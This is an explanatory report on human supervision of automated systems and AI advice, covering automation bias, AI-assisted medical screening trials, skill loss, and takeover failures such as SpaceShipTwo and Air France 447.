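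A check can also create more errors than it removes. In the last row, the person catches 90% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrules only 1% of its correct advice, but correct advice is so much more common that the person overrules more correct advice than wrong advice. The check may still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much more serious than the ones it creates.

The choice of cases sent to the checker also matters. In Cazares's example, a second, better scanner examines only the 590 items that the first one flagged. It confirms 88 of the 90 real threats among them and clears all but 25 of the harmless items, so 78% of the final alarms are real. But the two scanners together catch only 88 of the 100 threats, because the first misses ten and the second wrongly clears two. A person who reviews only alarms likewise can't catch the threats that the machine missed.

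### The SpaceShipTwo accident

A machine can also check a person. On 31 October 2014 nothing checked the copilot of SpaceShipTwo, a rocket-powered craft that Scaled Composites was testing for the space tourism company Virgin Galactic. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015).

SpaceShipTwo had a "feather", a tail assembly that pivoted upward to slow the craft as it fell back into the atmosphere. Locks held it down during the climb. The copilot was supposed to release them at Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound), when the airflow would hold the tail down. He released them at about Mach 0.8, some ten seconds after the craft dropped from its carrier aircraft. At that speed the air pushed the tail upward with more force than its actuators could resist, so the feather opened by itself and the craft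 broke apart within seconds. The copilot died, and the pilot survived with serious injuries.

The copilot was an experienced test pilot who had completed 112 simulator runs since August. But he was working from memory under time pressure, with vibration and acceleration that the simulator did not reproduce. The simulator also did not show what would happen if someone unlocked the feather too soon.

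Unlocking the feather during the climb was a safety measure. If the locks jammed, the crew would find out in time to shut down the motor before Mach 1.8 and glide home. A caution message appeared if the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5, less than three seconds after Mach 1.4. The design therefore protected against unlocking too late but not too early. The NTSB suggests that the copilot may have been anxious to avoid an abort. Four days earlier he had unlocked late in the simulator, and the team had discussed it with him afterward. Aborting was fairly safe, but the wish to avoid it may have contributed to the error.

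Scaled had recognised that an uncommanded opening of the feather during the climb would be catastrophic. Its analysis put the probability within the company's limit of one in a million, but it assumed that the crew would always unlock the feather at the right time. Under that assumption, the feather could open only if both the left and right actuation systems failed. If pilots unlocked too early even once in 10,000 flights, the probability of that error alone would be 100 times the limit. The other pilot was too busy flying to cross-check the speed before the feather was unlocked.

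A lock that held the handle in place until Mach 1.4 would probably have prevented the accident. The copilot moved the handle too early, and the NTSB found it unlikely that he had misread the speed. The lock could therefore have used the same speed reading as his display, since sharing data weakens a check only against errors that come from the data.

Blocking an action makes sense when the action is catastrophic at the wrong moment and nobody has a good reason to take it then, as with unlocking the feather near the speed of sound. The control for shutting down the motor should stay available, since the crew might need it at any moment and a needless shutdown only wastes a test flight.

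Virgin Galactic later added a device that blocks the feather handle during critical phases of flight. If such a device failed and kept the handle locked after Mach 1.4, it would create the problem that early unlocking was meant to reveal. This one leaves the handle free if it fails, and the crew can also override it with actions distinct from the normal unlocking movement. A pilot can still unlock the feather deliberately, but is much less likely to do so by mistake.

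### Unknown numbers and real operators

To apply the threshold rule, operators need a base rate and a measure of the harm from each kind of error, and they often have none of these. The rate of a rare failure is especially hard to estimate, because a team may test a machine for years without seeing one. Weighing the harms may require comparing one patient's death with another's unnecessary surgery, and people reasonably disagree about that.

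A rough estimate of how common a problem is can sometimes be enough to decide how to act on an alarm. If the bleeding alarm has the same 99% and 1% rates as the first example, pausing the drug is right if bleeding is more common than about 1 case in 5,000, and operating at once is right only if it is more common than about 1 in 250. A hospital that knows only that the rate is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000 can therefore conclude that it should pause the drug but not operate at once.

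Even with good figures, people rarely calculate whether to act. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, report that doctors have not widely used the threshold model because the thresholds it gives often seem implausibly far from those they use in practice. The researchers suggest that people do not always minimise expected cost, but also that analysts have misapplied the model and left out patients' values. A doctor who departs from the model is therefore not necessarily wrong.

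Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants gained two points for a correct response to the alarm system and lost two for a wrong one, so the threshold for acting on an alarm was 50%. They learned how often the alarms were right, but in the first experiment they could not check individual alarms. The best strategy was therefore to follow every alarm if most were right and ignore every alarm if most were wrong.

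When 70% or 90% of alarms were right, 16 of 21 participants followed nearly all of them. When half or fewer were right, 16 of 35 ignored nearly all of them, but another 16 followed some and ignored others. Mixing responses can lower accuracy. If 30% of alarms are right, a person who follows a random 30% of them will be correct 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignores them all.

In a second experiment, participants could check an alarm by leaving their other task for about eight seconds. They checked most alarms even when only 10% were right, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. Manzey and colleagues regard some of this checking as excessive because it took time from the other task. But the participants were students who lost two points for a missed alarm. Checking this often might well be correct where a missed alarm could kill someone.

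Operators could follow the rule more easily if procedure writers did the calculation in advance. A procedure could have the doctor pause the drug at the first alarm and order a scan before operating. The writers would need to revise it whenever the alarm's settings or the mix of patients changed, since either change can move the probability across a threshold.

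## How well do trained people use machine advice?

In many tasks, machine advice helps trained people detect more problems, but it also leads them into mistakes they would probably have avoided alone. Experience seems to reduce these mistakes but not eliminate them. Trained people also reject good advice, and they may get worse at a task they usually do with a machine's help.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. Complacency means checking a machine less than its failure rate and the stakes require. Both are forms of over-reliance. The opposite error is disuse, which means ignoring or switching off a machine that would have helped. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that the harm from automation bias has ranged from false legal accusations to deaths, and describes the bias as a particular danger in military operations.

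An experiment in which people follow bad advice shows bias only if they had better evidence and gave it too little weight. A participant in the docking example could be right to follow a fallible system, even when its advice is bad.

### The engine that was not on fire

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) described how professional pilots performed in simulated flights when the automation failed. In some events the automation did not report a problem, and a pilot who relied on it could miss the problem, which is called an omission error. In others the automation gave a false message, and a pilot who obeyed it without checking made a commission error.

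All the pilots who received a false message reporting an engine fire shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would only reduce the engine to idle in that situation. They justified the shutdown by recalling several other fire indicators, none of which had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory. She suggests that experience can work against pilots here because they see what they expect to see.

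The false memories make it unlikely that the pilots had noticed the missing indicators and decided to shut down the engine as a precaution, which can be sensible even on weak evidence. Because of such memories, investigators also cannot safely rely on a pilot's account of what he or she checked.

Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this only in a later analysis, and their attempt to make some pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

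Mosier argues that expertise gives so little protection because flying has changed. Pilots used to judge height, distance and weather by looking out of the window, and experienced pilots could do this quickly by recognising a familiar picture. A cockpit display can look just as familiar but mislead them, because the meaning of a number depends on the mode. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg, France. The pilots had probably intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the mode they were using, the same setting made the aircraft descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The two set-ups look much alike, so a pilot has to read the mode as well as the number.

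People also miss things without a machine's help. In *Automation*, Skitka tested how much the machine contributes by giving 80 students a simplified flying task and half of them an automated aid. The students followed a moving target with a joystick, reported their position at points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced events and recommended responses, but it missed 6 of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction in another 6. The students who had it knew that it was fallible and that their gauges and map were always right, so they had no good reason to follow it when it disagreed with a gauge.

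The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly. Skitka does not report the "about 6" for students without the aid, but it follows from their total.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid made the students better overall but much worse when it failed. If they kept behaving the same way, the aid would stop being useful once it failed in about 20% of events. But that calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. An aid that fails mainly in the most dangerous situations could raise the average score and still make accidents more likely.

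In another of Skitka's experiments, students who worked in pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than students who worked alone.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that both affect experts as well as novices. Complacency is most common when other tasks compete for people's attention, so an operator who watches a machine closely in a quiet laboratory may check it much less in a busy cockpit. Practice does not eliminate complacency. It falls sharply when a machine's reliability varies over time, which implies that consistently good machines are the hardest to supervise.

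### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medicine offers a more direct test of experience, because researchers can show the same images to junior and senior doctors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

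| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. But even the most experienced chose the correct category for fewer than half of the images with a wrong suggestion.

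Over the 40 test images, these rates work out to about 62% correct for the inexperienced group, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists beat that score, and only by about one percentage point.

The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than the systems hospitals use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The error rate matters because the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong. That difference lowers average accuracy by 18 points if 30% of suggestions are wrong, but by only about 1 point if 2% are. The radiologists also never rated the images without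 a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done alone.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened blood vessels, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone but 23% when they saw the AI's marks. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones.

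Experience apparently protected readers fully in that study, but each group made only 30 readings of such scans, too few to rule out a modest effect. The form of the advice may also have helped. A mark on a scan, unlike a suggested category, shows the reader where to look, so an expert can see that the supposed aneurysm is something harmless.

Tests that score only how people classify an image can miss some of the harm from wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, residents (doctors training in a specialty) categorised breast images and decided what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, some residents still chose the right category, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the patient's management to fit the AI. The opposite combination, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in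 only 4.3% of evaluations.

AI can also mislead radiologists by leaving a cancer unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Similarly, Skitka's students missed more events when they had an aid that usually announced them. The eye-tracking study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

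Knowing about AI does not seem to be enough to prevent this. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how AI works and where it fails. Half then received advice from a language model with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. But the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have reduced the effect without removing it.

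The problem may not be specific to machines either. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. A hospital that replaced its software with a senior colleague might therefore see some of the same errors.

### When people ignore the machine

Over-reliance has attracted more attention, but patients can also suffer when a doctor rejects correct machine advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion and treats it as the opposite of automation bias.

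It is hard to tell disuse from good judgement, because many of the alarms that hospital staff ignore deserve little attention. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

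These figures imply that sepsis occurred in 6% to 7% of the stays. An alert raised the probability to 12%, while the absence of an alert lowered it only to about 5%. Staff who ignored the model would have lost little information. But by the threshold rule, 12% may still justify another look at the patient. Individual doctors could hardly work this out, since they see only one alert at a time.

In other cases the machine performs well but its users still gain little. In 2024 Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 50 physicians worked through six complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, in addition to their usual reference sources. According to Sánchez, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

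The effect of GPT-4 on the physicians' scores could plausibly be anywhere from a 4-point drop to an 8-point gain, so a modest benefit is possible. But the physicians with GPT-4 clearly performed worse than GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial did not test these explanations.

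Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its score is now mainly of historical interest. The difficulty it exposed could well be greater with a better model, because a doctor loses more by overruling a machine that is right more often. However, physicians in 2024 could not have known that GPT-4 would do so well on these cases, and scepticism towards a new tool was reasonable.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) used a quiz tournament to look more closely at how people decide whether to accept advice. The players were 23 experienced competitors with AI teammates built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. On some questions, the people had to agree on an answer before they saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and could then change it. This showed how the advice affected each answer.

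The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where it could have done so. They did much worse when one AI teammate agreed with their wrong answer and the other was right. They took the agreement as confirmation and failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time, and the strongest teams were especially prone to this. When people and AI disagreed, the AI teammates' stated confidence was hardly better than chance at indicating who was right.

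On other questions, the AI teammates could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer lost points. The team could mute them for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it active throughout, but they seldom chose the best moment. In 73% of cases they muted it too late, after avoidable errors. In 18% of cases they muted it too early, by almost ten questions in a game of 20, and lost correct answers. The same people relied on the machine too much at some times and too little at others, so making them more or less trusting overall would not have solved the problem.

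A quiz is very different from surgery because nobody gets hurt and players learn the right answer almost at once, which doctors often do not.

### Do patients benefit?

Experiments with planted errors show that a machine can mislead people, but not whether this outweighs the benefit of its good advice. To find that out, researchers need to compare patients treated with and without the machine.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, compared breast screening with and without AI support. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two methods. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

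*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the trial's final results. The table combines them with the trial's earlier figures for cancers found at screening.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
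| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, so the extra detections did not come from a tendency to raise more false alarms.

Interval cancers are those found between screenings. They are an important test because some are cancers that the radiologists missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed, as it aimed to, that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38, compared with 48).

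It is unknown whether women live longer when screening uses AI, because the trial did not measure deaths. It also did not measure overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which suggests that most of the additional cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Some of these would have become dangerous later, so the women benefit from early treatment, but others might never have caused harm and would be treated unnecessarily. The higher sensitivity does not show how many women benefit, because sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, including harmless ones.

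Trials of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, show a similar pattern. Repici and colleagues tested software that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the screen during the examination. Sánchez reports that the trial had 685 patients, and doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of those examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. Most of the increase came from small adenomas, and the trial did not follow patients long enough to see whether fewer developed cancer.

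These results favor AI assistance, and they come from much larger and more realistic studies than the evidence of automation bias does. Sánchez cautions that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and rarely to detect harm.

### Why the workflow matters

MASAI's results are compatible with the mammography experiment in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Radiologists in Sweden may also have accepted some of the software's mistakes, but such mistakes would have been much rarer, and the software was doing a different job. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three places where a hospital can put AI:

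- As an independent reader, it replaces one of the two radiologists. The other can judge the image without seeing the AI's result, so a disagreement between them is informative.
- As a triage tool, it sorts images by how likely they are to show cancer. Radiologists still make the decision, but the images they see may contain more cancers than usual, which can change how readily they call something suspicious.
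- As a concurrent aid, it gives its opinion before the radiologist decides. This involves the most interaction and gives automation bias the most opportunity.

MASAI combined triage with a concurrent aid. If the 44% reduction in readings came entirely from replacing two readings with one, almost nine in ten mammograms had a single reader. The hospital could concentrate its second readings on the images most likely to contain a cancer. A hospital that used the same software only to display suggestions, and kept two readers for every image, would save no readings and might detect a different number of cancers.

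The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the software's accuracy. Sánchez describes another example from stroke care, in which software detected blocked arteries on brain scans and a messaging system alerted the whole treatment team. Together they shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes, but faster detection and faster communication could each have contributed. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test the same model in different workflows.

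Sánchez suggests that AI helped with mammograms and colonoscopies but not with Goh's written cases because advice about images is easier to check. A radiologist can look at a spot that software has marked on a scan and decide within seconds whether the mark makes sense, but a doctor given a diagnosis in fluent prose by a language model has to redo much of the diagnostic work to find out whether it is right. This hypothesis is untested, but it fits the results. It implies that a more accurate model might help doctors very little unless they could tell when to believe it.

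Removing the person avoids automation bias but leaves nobody to correct the machine. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing the images. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease. This may work well where specialists are scarce and patients with a positive result then see one. It would be harder to defend where a single missed case could kill someone within hours.

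### Losing the skill

People who work with a machine's help may become less able to work without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published evidence of this from four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors were all experienced. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 ordinary examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. According to Sánchez, the decline remained after statistical adjustment for other differences between the examinations.

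The obvious explanation is that the doctors had grown used to waiting for the software to mark an adenoma and searched less carefully without it, but the study cannot rule out others. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have fallen for seasonal or organisational reasons. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. A doctor who searches less carefully may not have lost any skill, and might recover after a few weeks without the software.

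If the effect is real, though, having used AI lowered detection in examinations without it by 6 percentage points in Poland. Using AI raised detection by 14.4 points in Repici's trial. If both figures applied to the same hospital, patients would be better off on average if it used AI in more than about 30% of its examinations. The decline would matter most in hospitals that use AI only occasionally, or when the software is unavailable. It would also matter for adenomas that the software fails to mark, if doctors stop looking for them.

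Concern about skill loss is much older in aviation. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate, although they believed they had kept a high level of skill. Gillen tested them only once, so the study cannot show how well they flew earlier in their careers or prove that automation caused the problem. Whatever the cause, pilots who think their skills are intact have little reason to practise.

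Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, has studied which skills pilots lose. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports his concern that pilots who rely too heavily on automation can lose the critical thinking that lets them adapt to unexpected situations. Such a pilot may still fly a smooth turn by hand but be slow to work out why the aircraft is turning. Regular hand-flying in routine conditions would maintain handling skills but might do little for critical thinking.

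## Why is it hard to take over from a machine?

In a takeover, control passes from a machine to a person during operation. Machines tend to hand over control when conditions are already difficult, and the person taking over has usually been watching instead of acting and has had little practice.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who automate a job because people are unreliable still leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. An operator at a chemical plant might watch steady readings for months, then have to stabilise the plant by hand after a fault that the controller could not handle. Earlier operators learned how the plant behaves by making everyday adjustments, which the controller now makes.

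Manual skill also fades without use, as the evidence on pilots in the previous section suggests. Bainbridge describes how experienced operators move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while novices make it swing back and forth around the target. A skilled operator who is out of practice may also cause these swings, and then cannot easily tell whether they come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

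Some of this damage takes a generation to appear. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators supervised many of the automated plants of her time, and that the plants depended on skills later operators would never have the chance to learn.

Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. Operators get regular practice when alarms are frequent. If the plant almost never needs them, the organisation has to provide that practice through training, even though a good safety record makes the training look unnecessary.

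### How people fall out of the loop

Taking over from a machine is hard partly because operators struggle to stay attentive while it is working. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write numbers down without taking in what they mean.

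Automation also reduces operators' situation awareness. People who control a process by hand have a mental picture of it, including what they have just done and what they expect to happen next. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build this picture. Someone who takes over suddenly must act on whatever they can see at that moment.

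Automation can also hide the early stages of a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak and the controller keeps the level steady by gradually opening an inlet valve. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then it starts to fall. The operator then takes over a tank with a serious leak and no spare inflow. Someone working the valve by hand would probably have noticed having to open it further and further.

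Human-factors researchers call the resulting loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem. It can affect even operators who are formally "in the loop" if they no longer keep track of what they approve.

### The time budget

A takeover succeeds only if the person finishes it before harm occurs:

T_harm > t_notice + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_act

T_harm is the time from the start of the failure until harm occurs. The terms on the right are the times the person needs to notice the failure, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out. The last term includes the machine's response time.

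Suppose a navigation fault makes a drone drift towards a crane, which it will hit in 30 seconds. The figures in the table are invented.

| Remote operator | Notice | Diagnose | Decide | Act | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the flight closely | 3 s | 8 s | 3 s | 4 s | 18 s | 12 s to spare |
| Has watched uneventful flights for an hour | 12 s | 15 s | 3 s | 4 s | 34 s | 4 s too late |
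| Same operator, with an alarm | 2 s | 15 s | 3 s | 4 s | 24 s | 6 s to spare |
| Same operator, with an alarm that identifies the fault | 2 s | 5 s | 3 s | 4 s | 14 s | 16 s to spare |

An alarm helps operators notice a problem sooner but may not speed up diagnosis, which takes longest in this example. Some takeovers can also come too late even when the average time is within the limit. If operators with the simple alarm need 24 seconds on average, and their times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, about 16% of takeovers will take longer than the 30 seconds available.

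People can sometimes act before they understand the fault. An operator who has practised pressing a "hover" button whenever the alarm sounds might stop the drone within 5 seconds, and would then have until the battery runs out to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge recommended such rehearsed responses to gain time. They work only where operators know a response that is safe for nearly every fault the alarm might signal. Hovering, for example, would not help if the fault were in the motors.

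Bainbridge concluded that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within a few seconds. She thought engineers should not build a system if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether being out of the loop slows people down. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies specialists' rules) and had varying amounts of control over the decisions. The system then failed. After the failure, people with lower situation awareness made slower decisions, and awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out an answer to passively receiving one. Skills would hardly fade during one experiment, so it seems passivity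 can slow recovery even in people who still know how to do the task.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a broader pattern that several of them had found in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With more automation, people and machines performed better in routine conditions and people had less work. But people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Performance after failures declined most steeply when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action.

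More automation can be safer overall despite the lumberjack effect. Suppose a modest system leads to serious errors in 10 of every 10,000 routine operations and people fail to recover from 10% of its breakdowns, while a more automated system leads to 4 errors per 10,000 but people fail to recover from 40% of its breakdowns. If both break down equally often, the more automated system is safer as long as each breaks down less than about once in 500 operations. Designers therefore need to know how often the machine will fail as well as how badly people recover.

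Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), doubt that the effect applies to professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included participants who were not students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. However, the meta-analysis recorded any statistically insignificant difference as no difference, so this result is weak evidence that the effect is absent.

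Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator and found that situation awareness was better with more automation. Wickens and colleagues object that this did not test the lumberjack effect, because the automation, which guided the operators through procedures, kept working while a valve in the plant failed. There were only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning replied to these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and remained sceptical.

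The experiment does suggest that automation can help professionals deal with a fault in the equipment it monitors. Coping with a failure of the automation itself is a different task, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the size of the effect in real workplaces is still uncertain.

Jamieson and Skraaning also object to ranking whole systems by their level of automation. They cite a US aviation working group that found several airlines had taught pilots a fixed set of ranked levels and then abandoned it. Pilots can turn on the autopilot, automatic thrust and steering guidance separately, so many combinations don't clearly fit any one level.

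Earlier studies disagree about how partially automated driving affects mental workload, according to the meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

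In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored simulated autonomous cars and drones. They reported lower situation awareness and higher workload with drones, where hazards could come from above and below as well as from the sides. A vest that vibrated to show a hazard's direction improved their reported awareness without adding to their workload, even when the screens were off.

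The drone trials also suggest how short a time budget can be. Up to three other drones approached at 15 metres per second from about 50 metres away, and would cover that distance in just over three seconds. But participants only reported the hazards and never had to take control. They were also expecting the hazards, which came about ten seconds into each trial, so the experiment does not show how people would respond after an uneventful hour.

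### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French authority that investigates aviation accidents.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the emergency began, leaving two copilots in charge, at night and in cloud, at about 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", under which the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, to "alternate law", which lacks this protection. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet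 the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

The aircraft was still flyable. The pilot had to correct any roll by hand, but the controls would have kept the pitch nearly level without any input. The copilot in the right seat, the less experienced of the two, took over immediately. He moved his stick almost fully from side to side and pulled it back, so the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed.

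| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The right-seat copilot takes control, and two brief stall warnings sound |
| 11 s | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again, and the aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
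| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree again |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The computers had detected the inconsistent speeds but did not report them to the crew. The messages listed consequences instead, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. Another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have made the stall warning harder to recognise.

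The flight director, a set of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, made matters worse. It stayed on when the autopilot disconnected. The bars disappeared and then returned, and they showed a nose-up command as the stall warning sounded. BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow them. He may also have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign of excessive speed.

The stall warning was misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds, when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. BEA concluded that these stops and starts added to the captain's confusion.

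The crew noticed the failure at once but never completed the diagnosis, and they had much less than four minutes and 23 seconds to act. After about two minutes the aircraft was falling with its wings at roughly 40 degrees to the airflow, and BEA doubted that a crew could have recovered from there unless it was exceptionally purposeful. The pilot's climb had used up most of the time. Unlike the drone in the earlier example, the aircraft was not heading for a collision when the automation disconnected, and its speed displays recovered within about a minute. A wrong first response can shorten the time to harm, so it helps if the person taking over has a safe way to keep things steady while working out the fault.

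Bainbridge's argument fits part of this accident. Because automation normally flies the cruise, the pilots had no experience of flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. But all three had completed a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous several months. That exercise produced no warning messages, while the real failure produced many. The copilots had also practiced stalls, but at low altitude and knowing when to expect the warning.

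The Air France 447 accident is poor evidence that pilots stop paying attention when a machine flies. Minutes earlier, the copilots had discussed the weather, warned the cabin crew of turbulence, changed course and slowed down. Some causes also had little to do with the takeover. The captain left without formally naming a deputy, and AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that authorities knew about the airspeed probes' weakness but had not required airlines to replace them.

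Airliners that lose the autopilot and the speed readings usually do not crash. The BEA examined other cases of airliners losing reliable speed readings while cruising. None of those crews applied the emergency manoeuvre for the fault either, and crews often doubted the stall warning, but they survived. We cannot tell from one accident whether a clear message about the speeds, a better stall warning or more practice would have been enough to save Air France 447.

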